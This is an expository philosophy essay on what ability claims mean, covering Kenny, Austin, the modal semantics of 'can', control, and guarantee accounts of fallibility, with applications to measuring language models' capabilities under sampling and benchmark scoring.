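# What it means to be able to do something, for people and for AI systems

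## What an ability claim says

An ability is a power to do something, such as swim, type or speak French. People keep their abilities while they are asleep or busy with other things, so having an ability is different from using it. Aristotle mentions thinkers who held that a builder can build only while building. He thought the view absurd, but if he is right, what determines whether a person can do something she is not doing now? Philosophers have asked this mostly because of free will (could she have done otherwise?), and logicians and linguists because they want a theory of the word "can". Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, complains that the two groups have hardly talked to each other, although each has a default answer and the two answers cannot both be right. The companies and public institutes that test AI systems now face the question too, because they publish claims about systems'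 "capabilities", and it is often unclear what would make such a claim true.

A person can succeed at something without being able to do it, or fail at something they are able to do. The philosopher Anthony Kenny imagined a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and could not do it again. Kenny used the case, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), to deny that doing a thing entails being able to do it. In *Ifs and Cans*, Austin (1956) describes missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions, and he adds that a human ability is by nature liable to fail now and then, perhaps for no reason.

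Suppose an AI system solves a hard mathematics problem once in twenty attempts. Its nineteen failures look like the darts player's record, but the darts player cannot repeat the hit, whereas the system, if left running, will on average produce another correct solution within twenty more attempts. A correct argument several pages long is also less likely to be a fluke than a single hit at darts. It is not obvious which of the two cases the system resembles.

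The systems in question are mostly language models, programs whose numerical settings come from training on large amounts of text. They can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next because their answers are usually chosen partly at random. A user gives the model a prompt, which is the text it is to continue or respond to. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At zero the software always takes the most likely one, and a model that solves the problem once in twenty attempts at a higher temperature may then solve it nearly every time or never. A success rate therefore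 applies to a given prompt and given settings. Evaluators usually measure success rates with a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score also depends on that rule. If the rule allows one attempt, a system that succeeds once in twenty attempts has a 5% chance of getting credit for the problem. If it gives credit for any success in a hundred independent attempts, the chance is above 99%.

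### The readings of "can"

Some disputes about what a person or a system can do are only disputes about the word "can". *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) gives an example from darts. Jo needs a bullseye to win, and her small child Susie demands to take the throw, insisting that she can hit the bullseye. Susie hardly ever hits the board and has never got a dart to stick. Her claim is true on the circumstantial reading of "can", which means only that something may happen given the facts, because she might hit the bullseye on this throw. On the agentive reading, she is claiming that hitting the bullseye is within her power, and the natural paraphrase is "I'm able to hit the bullseye". *Agentive Modals* treats this second claim as neither clearly true nor clearly false, and counts that in-between status among the facts that a theory of ability has to explain.

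"Can" also expresses permission. An umpire who tells Susie that she can throw now is giving her permission, and she could have either permission or skill without the other. The difference is easy to miss with AI systems. When a chatbot turns down a request with the words "I can't help with that", it is often because its developer has restricted it, and the system may be able to do what the user asked.

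Paraphrasing with "able" is a useful but imperfect test for the agentive reading. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, points out that "He is able to apply for a British passport" may be true of any British citizen, even one who could never fill in the form correctly, because "able" here refers to an opportunity. Austin had already noticed that "can" sometimes ascribes only an ability, sometimes only an opportunity, and sometimes both, which he called the "all-in" sense. A man who knows how to read but has no copy of *Emma* in the house can read *Emma* in the first sense but not in the other two.

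### Dispositions and knowing how

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and sugar is soluble even if it stays dry. Dispositions like these resemble abilities in that a thing can have them without showing them, and some philosophers think that abilities are a special kind of disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts by distinguishing the two, defining abilities as powers that only agents have and that relate them to actions. The power to speak French is therefore an ability, but the power to understand it is not, because understanding French is typically not an action.

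Jaster draws the boundary more widely and includes digesting, smelling and unintentionally reading street signs, arguing that people plainly have or lack the ability to do these things. This wider use is helpful for AI because it lets us ask whether a language model is able to translate a sentence, in the sense of having a power that relates it to something it does, without first deciding whether the model is an agent or whether its outputs are actions.

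Knowing how to do something can also differ from being able to do it. A retired ski instructor who is no longer physically able to ski still seems to know how to ski, and could still teach it. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, discusses a stronger case, in which Pat has taught complex ski stunts for twenty years, with Olympic competitors among his students, but has never been able to do them himself. In 2009 Bengson, Moffett and Wright put this case to 190 people, and 81% judged both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he is unable to do them.

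The result is awkward for philosophers who follow Gilbert Ryle and take knowing how to be a kind of ability. It seems to favour Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who take knowing how to do something to be knowing, of some way, that it is a way to do it. Barker thinks this conclusion is premature, because Pat knows how one does the stunts, or how his students could do them, but doesn't know a way he could do them himself, which is the knowledge Stanley and Williamson set out to analyse. Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, finds two readings of "knows how", only one of which entails ability. Alice can tell her students exactly what to do, so she knows how to ski, but if she tries it herself and keeps falling, it becomes natural to say she doesn't. Some languages may mark the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's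 *Knowledge How*, some philosophers claim that if Mario lacks the ability to swim, an Italian speaker can still truly say "Mario sa come nuotare" (Mario knows how to swim), but not "Mario sa nuotare" (literally "Mario knows to swim").

We do not need to settle the dispute about knowledge here. Barker does not call it incorrect to say that Pat knows how, so all sides accept an ordinary use of the phrase that does not imply ability. A language model that explains long multiplication without a mistake but then gets the product wrong would be in a similar position. Its explanation is stronger evidence that it can explain the method than that it can multiply.

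### General and specific ability

A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the specific ability to serve, which means she is in a position to do it now, in her actual circumstances. If she were miles from any court without a racquet, she would lack the specific ability but keep the general ability, which survives when circumstances prevent its use. Alfred Mele uses himself as an example in a passage that Kittle quotes. He is able to golf, although he has not played for years, but he is not able to golf just now because he is in his office. Both statements can be true because the first is about his general ability and the second is about his specific ability.

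Honoré's *Can and Can't* (1964) already separated a general from a particular "can". Later writers have used many names for similar distinctions ("all-in", "local", "token", "wide"), so it helps to check what an author means before agreeing or disagreeing. It is fairly settled that a specific ability takes more than an opportunity, and that a general ability takes more than a single success. To have a specific ability, the subject must also be in a fit state; a cyclist with a broken leg may be unable to ride the bicycle in front of her. To illustrate general ability, Jaster quotes Honoré's example of a typist who claims to type sixty words a minute. She means that she normally succeeds when she tries, not that she once did it by a fluke.

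Philosophers disagree about whether general abilities explain specific ones or the reverse. A specific ability may be a general one plus an opportunity, or having a general ability may consist in having the specific one across a certain range of circumstances. The distinction is easy to apply to a language model in simple cases. While its servers are down, a model that translates Greek well has the general ability but lacks the specific one. It is harder to say which circumstances should count when the servers are up and the model translates well after one prompt and badly after another.

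Three further distinctions cut across this one.

- **Simple and intentional ability.** Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six, in the thin sense in which people are able to do whatever they in fact do. Mele calls this a simple ability. An intentional ability requires some control over the result, though how much is a matter of dispute.
- **Narrow and wide ability.** Kadri Vihvelin calls an ability narrow if the subject has it because of its internal make-up, so that perfect duplicates under the same laws of nature share all their narrow abilities. Wide abilities depend on the surroundings too. Two identical copies of a model have the same narrow abilities, but if only one of them has access to a calculator, their wide abilities differ.
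- **Global and local ability.** A global ability works across many kinds of circumstances and a local one across few. Kittle imagines Marvin, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one particular song, and Margot, who can do it to any music at all. Both keep their general ability when no music is playing, so the contrast between general and specific ability does not capture the difference between them. Marvin's ability is simply more local than Margot's. A model that solves a type of problem only when the prompt has one exact wording is like Marvin.

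### Possible worlds

Theories of ability differ in ways that are easiest to state with a tool from logic. A possible world is a complete way that things might be, and the actual world is one of them. Take some set of worlds as the relevant ones, and let A be a sentence such as "Jane rides her bike". Then:

◇A ("possibly A") is true if and only if A is true at some relevant world.

□A ("necessarily A") is true if and only if A is true at all relevant worlds.

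Possibility and necessity can each be defined from the other, since A is necessary exactly when it is not possible that A is false. Whether an ability claim is true depends on which possible worlds are relevant. Suppose a thief has taken Jane's bike. If the relevant worlds only have to match the actual world in the lasting facts about Jane's body and training, she rides her bike in some of them. If they must also include the theft, she rides it in none. So "Jane can ride her bike" may be true in one conversation and false in another, although nothing about Jane has changed.

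According to Robert Stalnaker, "If A were true, B would be true" holds if and only if B is true at the nearest world where A is true, that is, the world most like the actual one apart from whatever A requires. To judge whether Jane would ride to work if she had her bike back, we consider a world where she has it back and as little else as possible is different. Worlds where she also breaks her leg that morning are further away, so they do not count. Sometimes the facts do not determine which world is nearest, as with "If Susie threw the dart, it would hit the bullseye." Mandelkern and colleagues follow Stalnaker in treating such a conditional as neither determinately true nor determinately false.

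Accounts of ability disagree about what makes "She can swim across the river" true. On one view, she must swim across at some relevant world. On another, she must do so at all of them, which makes the claim a kind of guarantee. On a third, she must swim across at the nearest world where she tries. A more recent, related view requires that some action be available to her such that she would get across if she tried it. Other views require a disposition to swim across when she tries or, in Jaster's case, success in a large enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to swim across.

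These views can imply different answers about whether the system that solves its problem once in twenty attempts is able to solve it. A correct solution is possible but not guaranteed. There may be no fact about whether the next attempt would succeed, and someone has to decide whether 5% is enough. Several of the views also rely on trying or intending, which is straightforward for a swimmer but much less so for a program that samples one token after another.

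## Ability as a kind of possibility

The simplest theory treats "can" as the possibility operator (◇) of modal logic, with the context of the conversation determining which possible worlds are relevant. The standard form of this view comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) and the linguist Angelika Kratzer's *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (1977).

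Lewis uses speaking Finnish as an example. An ape can't speak Finnish because its larynx and nervous system rule it out. Lewis's own larynx and nervous system don't, so relative to those facts he can speak it. But he has had no training in the language, and relative to a larger set of facts that includes this, he can't. Whether he can speak Finnish therefore depends on which facts we count as relevant. Lewis adds that switching to "is able to" or "has the capacity to" doesn't help, because what these phrases mean depends on the relevant facts in the same way.

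### Modal base and ordering source

Kratzer's version has two parameters. The modal base, f, assigns to each world w the facts about w that we hold fixed. Write ∩f(w) for the set of worlds where all of those facts obtain. The ordering source, g, assigns to w a set of standards, such as what is normal at w or what somebody's obligations require. One world ranks at least as high as another if it meets every standard that the other meets. Best(f, g, w) is the set of worlds in ∩f(w) that no other world in ∩f(w) outranks. Then:

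"S can do A" is true at w if and only if S does A at some world in Best(f, g, w).

If there are no standards in play, all the worlds in ∩f(w) rank equally and only the modal base matters. The case of Jane and her stolen bicycle is like this. Let w be the actual world, and compare two modal bases:

f₁(w) = {Jane is healthy, Jane has learned to ride}

f₂(w) = {Jane is healthy, Jane has learned to ride, a thief has Jane's bike}

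At some worlds in ∩f₁(w) the thief chose a different street, and at some of those Jane rides her bike today. So "Jane can ride her bike" is true relative to f₁, which a friend planning a cycling holiday would have in mind. At every world in ∩f₂(w) the thief has the bike and Jane doesn't ride it, so the sentence is false relative to f₂, which a colleague wondering how Jane will get home would have in mind. Because f₂ contains everything in f₁ plus one more fact, ∩f₂(w) is a subset of ∩f₁(w). Without an ordering, then, holding more facts fixed can make a true ability claim false but never a false one true.

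The ordering source is needed for cases like one in *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020), where someone says "I can't come to the party; I have to look after my children." Nothing about her physical condition or the bus timetable prevents her from going, and there are worlds where she leaves the children and goes. But those worlds rank low by the standard of her obligations, and she doesn't go in any of the best worlds.

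The same rule covers general and specific ability. For general ability, f₁ holds fixed only lasting facts about the person. For specific ability, f₂ also holds fixed her present state and surroundings. A tennis player without a racquet serves in some worlds where she has the same training, but in none where her circumstances are also the same.

Even for a specific ability, we can't hold everything fixed. If the modal base contained every fact about w, including what Jane is doing, w would be the only world left and Jane would be able to do only what she does. The thinkers who held that a builder can build only while building accepted this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter van Inwagen holds fixed the past and the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws settle everything that happens later, so each person is again able to do only what she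 does. Christian List holds fixed the facts at the level of agents but not all the physical ones, which leaves more than one course of action open.

### The case for a single rule

Schwarz makes the best case for the possibility view by considering how many things "Charley can play the piano" can mean. It may be true while Charley is on an Arctic expedition with no piano. If he has a broken arm, it is true in one sense and false in another. If he has a disability and has never had a lesson, it may still be true when we are asking which instruments he could learn. And when he lands at the airport after the expedition, he may say he is glad he can play the piano again, meaning that one will soon be within reach. If each of these were a separate meaning of "can", the word would have dozens of meanings, and we couldn't explain what they had in common. On the possibility view, "can" has the same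 meaning in every case, and its uses differ only in which facts we hold fixed.

The rule also covers uses of "can" that have nothing to do with ability. For permission, the relevant worlds are those where people obey the rules. For "You can't have seen her, she's overseas", they are those that fit what we know. Many languages use the same words for ability as for these other kinds of possibility, which Schwarz thinks can't be a coincidence. "Must" becomes □, so "I must sneeze" is true if I sneeze at every relevant world. The view also explains why "ought" implies "can". If what Charley ought to do is what he does at the best of the relevant worlds, then he does it at some relevant world, so he can do it.

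Charley's ability to play the Moonlight Sonata depends on his fingers and his years of practice, so it may sound absurd to say that it depends on what happens at other worlds. Schwarz agrees that the ability depends on facts about Charley, and follows Lewis in treating the other worlds as a way of describing this one. Charley plays the sonata at some relevant world because we hold fixed the dexterity and muscle memory he has in this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry, that a person's abilities shouldn't depend on what speakers happen to be interested in. The defender can reply that Jane's abilities stay the same when the conversation changes, and only the meaning of the sentence about her changes. This reply is fair, but it limits what we can learn from the theory, because someone who wants to know what Jane is able to do still has to decide which facts to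 hold fixed, and the theory doesn't specify which.

Choosing which facts to hold fixed is harder than Lewis's example suggests. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, so if "compatible" means logically compatible, adding Lewis's lack of training to the facts doesn't make it false that he can speak Finnish. We could also hold fixed the laws of nature and the state of his brain, but he might still produce a correct Finnish sentence by making noises at random. The most serious objections to the view concern this kind of luck.

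### Acts that happen at no possible world

Jack Spencer objected in 2017 that someone can be able to do a thing even if there is no possible world where she does it, though this seems obviously false. *It Is Impossible to Be Able to Do the Impossible* (Hausmann 2023) quotes his cases in full. In one of them, determinism is true, h is the initial conditions of the universe, and l is its laws. A bright student, G, was at home with flu on the day her physics class covered h and l, and she never comes to believe that they hold. Many of her classmates know that they hold, the claim isn't too long or complex for her, and nothing special stands in her way. Spencer concludes that G is able to know that h and l hold.

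But there is no possible world where she knows it. To know something, a person must believe it, and it must be true. At any world where h and l both hold, everything happens as it actually does, so G doesn't believe that they hold. At any other world they don't both hold, so nobody knows that they do. Spencer's second case, which doesn't depend on determinism, is about a student who never comes to believe that the actual world is actual.

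Hausmann replies that in the standard logics of conditionals, "If A were true, B would be true" holds for every B whenever A is impossible. Since it is impossible for G to know that h and l hold, it follows that if G knew this, life on earth would become a paradise, with everybody's consent and without harm to anyone. Spencer must therefore accept that somebody is able to do something with this result, which Hausmann finds incredible. The same logic implies that doing this would also turn the earth into a hell, so it would be both true and not true that G ought to do it.

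The weak point is the rule that everything follows from an impossible supposition. Squaring the circle is impossible, but it seems false that if Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. Hausmann answers that the rule is a theorem of the standard systems. But a defender of Spencer can deny that those systems apply to impossible suppositions, and say that if G had known the laws, she would have done a little better in her exam.

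Spencer's judgement may have a less drastic explanation. At nearby worlds where G went to school that day, the initial conditions or the laws are very slightly different, and she learns the ones that hold there. Perhaps we mean this when we call her able to know them. Even if Spencer is right, the possibility view fails only for rather exotic acts, whereas luck is common in ordinary ones.

### Doing without being able

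Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, asks whether ability obeys the principles of modal logic. One of them is A → ◇A, or "if S does A, then S can do A". The possibility view implies it whenever we hold only facts fixed and use no ordering:

1. Suppose that S does A at the actual world, w.
2. Everything in f(w) is a fact about w, so w itself belongs to ∩f(w).
3. So S does A at some world in ∩f(w).
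4. So "S can do A" is true at w.

Kenny thinks the conclusion is often false. His hopeless darts player hits the bullseye without being able to. Pope Pius XII used to address American servicemen in English, but he was not, in the normal sense, able to speak it. He recited a speech that, Kenny was told, an Irish monsignore had written and an elocutionist had coached him to deliver. Kenny never remembers whether "seize" is an exception to the "i before e" rule, so he guesses, and spells it correctly half the time. He allows that a single performance may be enough to show ability if the task is too hard to do by luck, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. But under the principle, a single performance is always enough.

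The spelling example is harder to explain away than the Pope example. The Pope *was* able to recite his speech, and he was speaking English only in a thin sense, so perhaps he never did the thing he was unable to do. But Kenny spells the word correctly, which is exactly what he says he can't do.

A defender of the possibility view can accept the examples by adopting a weaker logic. The principle A → ◇A is valid only if every world is relevant to itself. The weakest of the standard modal logics, K, doesn't require this, so in K something may happen at w without happening at any world relevant to w. This means rejecting step 2. Mandelkern (2024) points out in *Week 1*, a set of seminar notes, that if we hold only facts fixed, the actual world is always relevant. To exclude it, we must hold fixed something false or rank worlds by a standard that the actual world fails to meet. For example, we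 might rank worlds with lucky hits below the rest. Then, when the darts player gets lucky, the actual world isn't among the best, and we can say that he hit the bullseye but wasn't able to.

### Red or black

Kenny's other objection survives the move to K. Given a pack of cards lying face down, he is able to pick out on request a card that is either red or black, since any card will do. He is not able to pick out a red card on request, and he is not able to pick out a black one. Let R be "Kenny picks a red card" and B "Kenny picks a black card". Then ◇(R ∨ B) should be true, while ◇R and ◇B should both be false. On the possibility view that is a contradiction:

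1. If ◇(R ∨ B) is true, there is a relevant world, v, where Kenny picks a card that is red or black.
2. At v, the card he picks is red, or it is black.
3. If it is red, he picks a red card at some relevant world, so ◇R is true.
4. If it is black, he picks a black card at some relevant world, so ◇B is true.
5. So ◇R is true or ◇B is true.

No step in the argument depends on which worlds are relevant, so the argument still holds in K, which drops the assumption that the actual world is among them. Changing the modal base or the ordering source does not block it either, provided that we keep the same ones for all three sentences. The argument works because a single world is enough to make an ability claim true, and at a single world each card has a colour. Mark Brown's repair therefore replaces the single world with a set of worlds.

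Kenny also rejects the principle that someone who can do A can do A-or-B, which is valid in the modal logic K. His example is that the President of the United States has the power to bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but not the power to bring it about that Moscow is either destroyed or not destroyed, since one or the other will be true whatever he does. Mandelkern thinks this example works for "can bring it about that", a phrase the card example doesn't depend on, but doubts that it works for plain "can".

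A version of the card problem arises for Mandelkern and colleagues' own theory, and they give two replies. The first concerns what someone can do right now. They say it is definitely true that he can draw a red card or can draw a black one, but there may be no fact about which, and this would explain why we are unwilling to assert either half. The second reply concerns what he can do in general. Someone who tries to draw a red card from an ordinary pack succeeds about half the time, and likewise for black, but he draws a red-or-black card every time. If being able to do something in general means succeeding in, say, at least two thirds of normal situations, Kenny's three judgements are all correct. This seems right about what "on request" means, but it gives up the idea that success in one possible world is enough for ability.

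### Susie's throw

Susie's offer to throw the winning dart raises the problem of luck before anyone has succeeded. She is unskilled, but her hitting the bullseye is compatible with the facts about her and her surroundings. There is therefore a relevant world where she hits it, so the possibility view makes "Susie can hit the bullseye on this throw" plainly true. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this for the circumstantial reading and reject it for the agentive one. *I Believe I Can φ*, an earlier paper by Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, called her claim clearly false. Their later verdict, that it is neither clearly true nor clearly false, is still a problem for the possibility view and makes the view harder to repair. If we hold enough fixed to exclude every world where she hits the bullseye, "Susie can't hit the bullseye" comes out true. But as Mandelkern observes, we shouldn't assert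 that either while we leave it open that she will hit it.

An obvious repair is to limit the relevant worlds to normal ones, by putting facts about what is normal into the ordering source. It isn't clear that this excludes the bullseye, which would be unlikely but not obviously abnormal. Even if it does, the repair fails, because people are able to do many things that they would never normally do. Susie speaks English, so she is able to utter "The world is everything that is the case", the first sentence of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. It would be at least as abnormal for a small child to say that as to hit a bullseye. If the normal worlds exclude the bullseye, they exclude the sentence too, and the theory wrongly implies that Susie can't utter it.

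Another repair is to rank the worlds by how many of her abilities Susie exercises in them. She can't exercise all of them at once, since she can't sit and stand at the same time, but in some worlds she exercises as many as possible. In some of these she also throws a dart that happens to land in the bullseye, so the theory still counts her as able to hit it. The theory is also now circular, because it uses her abilities to explain what her abilities are.

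### Control

Schwarz traces most of these problems to the fact that the rule counts accidental success as ability. Maisy is standing in front of a locked safe and doesn't know the combination, which is 448-961-5237. She can dial that number, but in the most natural sense she can't open the safe. Yet she opens the safe in every relevant world where she dials the number, so no single choice of relevant worlds makes it true that she can dial the number and false that she can open the safe. Ranking lucky worlds lower doesn't help, because she opens the safe by luck in every world where she deliberately dials the number without knowing what it does. If we demote those worlds, it is no longer true that she can dial the number. Schwarz sees no natural restriction on the worlds that would work, though he doesn't claim to have proved that none could.

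Schwarz nevertheless defends the possibility view by restricting what counts as doing the act. We already do this when we say that Tallulah can't move her paralysed left arm, although she could pick it up with her right hand. Moving it that way doesn't count. Similarly, when we say that Maisy can't open the safe, we don't count lucky openings. Schwarz calls this stronger sense of ability transparent. Roughly, it requires a relevant world where Maisy opens the safe because of a decision that gives her good reason to believe she will open it. In the weaker sense, which he calls effective, any opening counts, and Maisy *can* open the safe because she can dial the number.

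This solves the card problem. If DA stands for "S does A in the way that counts", then a transparent ability to do A is ◇DA. Kenny himself had suggested using a symbol like this to separate possibility from action. Someone who draws from a face-down pack has good reason to believe that his card will be red or black, but no such reason to believe that it will be red, or that it will be black. So D(R ∨ B) may be true at a world where DR and DB are both false, and step 2 no longer leads to the derivation's conclusion. Kenny's argument therefore refutes the simple rule, but not every theory that analyses ability with ◇.

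The weakness of the defence is that Schwarz's kind of control depends on what the agent has reason to believe, not on how well she performs. If a time traveller tells Betsy, a novice, that her next dart will hit the bullseye, Schwarz thinks Betsy can hit it even in the stronger sense. Most people would probably say she just knows that she will be lucky. Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, and Malte Willer have offered other defences of the possibility view.

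A thing without beliefs can have abilities only in Schwarz's weaker sense, and in *Ability, control, and chance* (2021) he expresses doubts about that sense. His account suggests that a program that takes in a text and prints a genuinely random string of symbols can translate *War and Peace* from Russian into English, because there is a world where it does. He considers excluding worlds with what Lewis called quasi-miracles, remarkable events of very low probability. The program then can't produce the translation, but it can still produce any particular string of gibberish. Schwarz isn't sure that this is better, since it seems odd that the program could generate one string but not another that is no less likely.

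The same difficulty arises for language models, though their output is far from random. At any temperature above zero, sampling gives every token some probability, unless the software discards the unlikely ones. If we hold fixed only the model, the prompt and the settings, then for any theorem with a proof that fits within the model's maximum output, there is a possible world where the model writes that proof. In the weaker sense, it is able to prove all these theorems. At temperature zero, the same facts leave just one possible output (apart from small numerical differences between runs), so the model can do only what it does, like the builder who can build only while building. It is hard to believe that one setting changes a model's abilities so much. To get more sensible answers, we would have to let the prompt vary at temperature zero and find some way to exclude chance successes at higher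 temperatures.

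## Ability as a guarantee of the outcome

Kenny's hopeless darts player might hit the bullseye, but nothing he could do would guarantee it. A natural response is that ability requires a way to guarantee the outcome. On this view, a person is able to do A if some course of action is open to her and every possible outcome of it includes her doing A. Kenny suggested an analysis of this kind, and Mark Brown developed it in *On the logic of ability* (1988).

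### Clusters of worlds

An action seldom settles everything that follows. When someone switches on a lamp, she may press the switch with any finger, and the neighbours may be doing anything at all, but in an ordinary house the lamp comes on every time. Brown represents an action by the set of possible worlds that it leaves open, which he calls a cluster. Standard modal logic relates each world to other single worlds. Brown relates each world to clusters, which we can think of as the actions open to the agent there:

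"S can bring it about that A" is true at w if and only if there is a cluster relevant at w such that A is true at every world in it.

The condition has two layers. "There is a cluster" works like ◇, and "at every world in it" works like □. We also have to assume that every cluster contains at least one world.

To see how this deals with Kenny's cards, shrink the pack to one red card and one black card, lying face down side by side. Kenny will take one of them. There are four worlds to consider:

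| World | Card he takes | Position of the red card | Colour he gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | left | left | red |
| w₂ | left | right | black |
| w₃ | right | left | black |
| w₄ | right | right | red |

Taking the left card corresponds to the cluster {w₁, w₂}, and taking the right card to {w₃, w₄}. He gets a red or black card at every world in either cluster, so he can pick a red-or-black card. But in each cluster the card is red at one world and black at the other, so he can't pick a red one, and he can't pick a black one. These are Kenny's three judgements, and they no longer conflict, because the colour may differ between worlds in the same cluster.

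Doing something no longer implies being able to do it, either. If w₁ is the actual world, Kenny takes the left card and gets a red one, but taking the left card might have given him a black one, so he wasn't able to pick a red card.

One of the two cards is red, so one of the two actions would give Kenny a red card, but he doesn't know which. If we hold the actual arrangement fixed, that action is certain to produce a red card. Brown's condition therefore agrees with Kenny only if each cluster includes both of the arrangements that Kenny can't tell apart.

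*Abilities and success* (Boylan 2019) gives a similar example with darts. A thrower may be sure to hit some point or other on the board, but it would be an extraordinary boast for her to claim that there is a particular point she can hit on this throw.

According to *Week 2*, another set of seminar notes (Mandelkern 2024), ◇ and □ each still obey the ordinary laws here, and only their combination behaves unusually. But if "can" has two layers when it expresses ability and one when it expresses permission, it no longer has the single meaning that made the possibility view attractive.

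Kaufmann (2026), in *Perspectives on possibility modals*, tries to recover the guarantee of the outcome. She sorts the relevant worlds into cells according to what the agent chooses, and counts "can A" as true if A holds throughout some cell. When no one's choice is at issue, she treats nature as the agent and lets it control everything. Each cell then contains just one world, so the condition reduces to ordinary possibility.

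### What an agent can see to

John Horty and Nuel Belnap reach a similar account of ability from a theory of action, in *The Deliberative Stit* (1995). ("Stit" is short for "sees to it that".) They picture time as a tree that branches towards the future. A history is one complete path through the tree, and at each moment the agent's choices divide the histories passing through it into groups. By choosing, the agent selects a group, but not a particular history within it. She sees to it that A if and only if:

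1. A is true on every history in the group she selects, and
2. A is false on some other history through the same moment.

An agent is able, at a given moment, to see to it that A if there is a history through that moment on which she does so. Nadathur (2020), in *Causal dependence in ability and actuality*, presents Belnap's version of this idea alongside Brown's as two ways of treating an ability as a hypothetical guarantee. Belnap's groups of histories play the same role as Brown's clusters.

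Brown's condition has no counterpart to clause 2. Moscow is either destroyed or not destroyed at every world in every cluster, so the condition implies that anyone who can do anything at all can bring this about. Kenny denied that even the President could do so, and clause 2 explains why.

*Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework* (2012) has a less artificial example. Susan, a good shot, stands with a gun in front of Tim, the last Tasmanian tiger. She can bring it about that the species is extinct. But if the species is extinct, every Tasmanian tiger other than Tim is dead, so Brown's condition implies that Susan can bring that about too, although she played no part in their deaths. Horty and Belnap avoid this result because the other tigers are dead on every history, whatever Susan chooses.

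Coalition logic, a standard framework for reasoning about what groups of agents can enforce, extends the same pattern to several agents who act at once. In the version in *A Logic of Inability* (Wang 2026), a group can ensure A if and only if its members have some joint action that makes A true whatever everyone else does. So a group is unable to ensure A if, for each of its joint actions, the others could act in a way that leaves A false. But the others may still be unable to prevent A. Suppose Ann and Ben each secretly choose heads or tails. Ann can't ensure that their choices match, because whichever she chooses, Ben could choose the other. Ben can't ensure that they differ either, because he has to choose without seeing what she chose.

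### Skilled but fallible agents

If Austin could have holed the putt he missed, in exactly those conditions, then the guarantee view is too strong. On that view, people would have hardly any abilities, because hardly any human skill guarantees success. Language models would have even fewer, because sampling usually leaves some chance of an error. A model that translates a sentence correctly 999 times in a thousand would count as unable to translate it.

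In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, Kikkert (2022) keeps the guarantee of success but limits it to the nearest possible worlds, where circumstances differ only slightly. Brown requires success in every world where the agent performs the action, including remote ones.

Kikkert requires success at all of the nearest worlds, not just most of them, because small risks add up. Suppose a translator exercises her ability to translate each sentence of a 300-sentence text. It seems to follow that she has exercised an ability to translate the whole text. But if a 99% chance of success were enough for each sentence, and the errors were independent, she would have only about a 5% chance of getting the whole text right, and her success would be too lucky to count as exercising an ability. The inference from the sentences to the text is open to doubt, though, because a basketball player may make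 each of fifty free throws by skill and still be lucky to make all fifty.

Kikkert calls this kind of robustness local control. The other dimension is global availability, which is greater the wider the range of circumstances in which the act is open to the agent. Writing R for local control and Gen for "generally", Kikkert distinguishes four claims about an agent and an act φ:

- **◇φ:** she has the option of φ-ing. This is true of anyone who rolls a six with a fair die.
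- **◇Rφ:** she has the option of φ-ing with local control. A learner driver may park in such a way that she would still have succeeded if things had been slightly different, even if there are few circumstances in which she could park at all.
- **Gen ◇φ:** she generally has the option of φ-ing. This is true of rolling a number below six, which nearly anyone can expect to do but nobody controls.
- **Gen ◇Rφ:** she generally has the option of φ-ing with local control, as an experienced driver does with parking.

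Which worlds are nearest depends on the act. Artemis hits an archery target, unaware that her brother Apollo has bewitched all the other targets to repel arrows. She could easily have aimed at a bewitched one and missed. For Kikkert, the nearest worlds are those at least as normal for the task as the actual one. Bewitched targets are not normal for archery, so they count against Artemis's ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings, but not against her ability to hit targets.

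Kikkert can therefore say that Austin has the general ability to hole short putts, and that even a specific ability doesn't require success at distant possible worlds. This may not satisfy Austin, because he missed in the very conditions in which he says he could have holed the ball. A world where he misses in those conditions seems to be among the nearest to the one where he holes it.

Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, offers a more lenient account, on which specific abilities can be fallible to different degrees. Suppose Austin is playing with Bennett, a professional. Both are able to hole the putt, but Austin would be luckier to do so. To measure this kind of luck, take a situation where the player holes the putt, and consider the situations that could easily have come about instead. Leave out any in which the player misses on purpose, since if Bennett misses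 out of pity for Austin, this doesn't reflect badly on her ability. The fragility of the success is the share of the remaining situations in which the player fails:

fragility = U / (S + U)

where S is the proportion of close situations with a success and U the proportion with an unintentional failure. If Austin succeeds in 80% of them, misses by accident in 15% and misses on purpose in 5%, the fragility is 15/95, or about 16%. His ability is as fallible as the least fragile success that is realistically open to him. "Austin is able to hole the putt" is true if at least one such success has a fragility below some threshold, which depends on the context. So Austin may be able to hole this putt, now, and still miss it.

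U includes failures where the agent never tries. Emma is certain to take a sweet from a bowl if she tries, but a lapse of attention might stop her from trying. Storrs-Fox concludes that her ability is slightly fallible. If we considered only situations where she tries, it would count as infallible.

### "Cannot" and "cannot but"

If "can" requires a guarantee of success, then "can't" is true whenever success isn't guaranteed. Mandelkern considers a fairly good darts player who often hits the bullseye but has no way to guarantee it. Brown's condition makes "I can't hit the bullseye" true when she says it, yet we would hesitate to agree. Similarly, suppose I am about to draw a card and will win if it is a club. "I can't win" sounds wrong, although I have no way to guarantee a club. Requiring only a high enough chance of success might help with the darts player, but not with the card, where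 the chance of winning is one in four.

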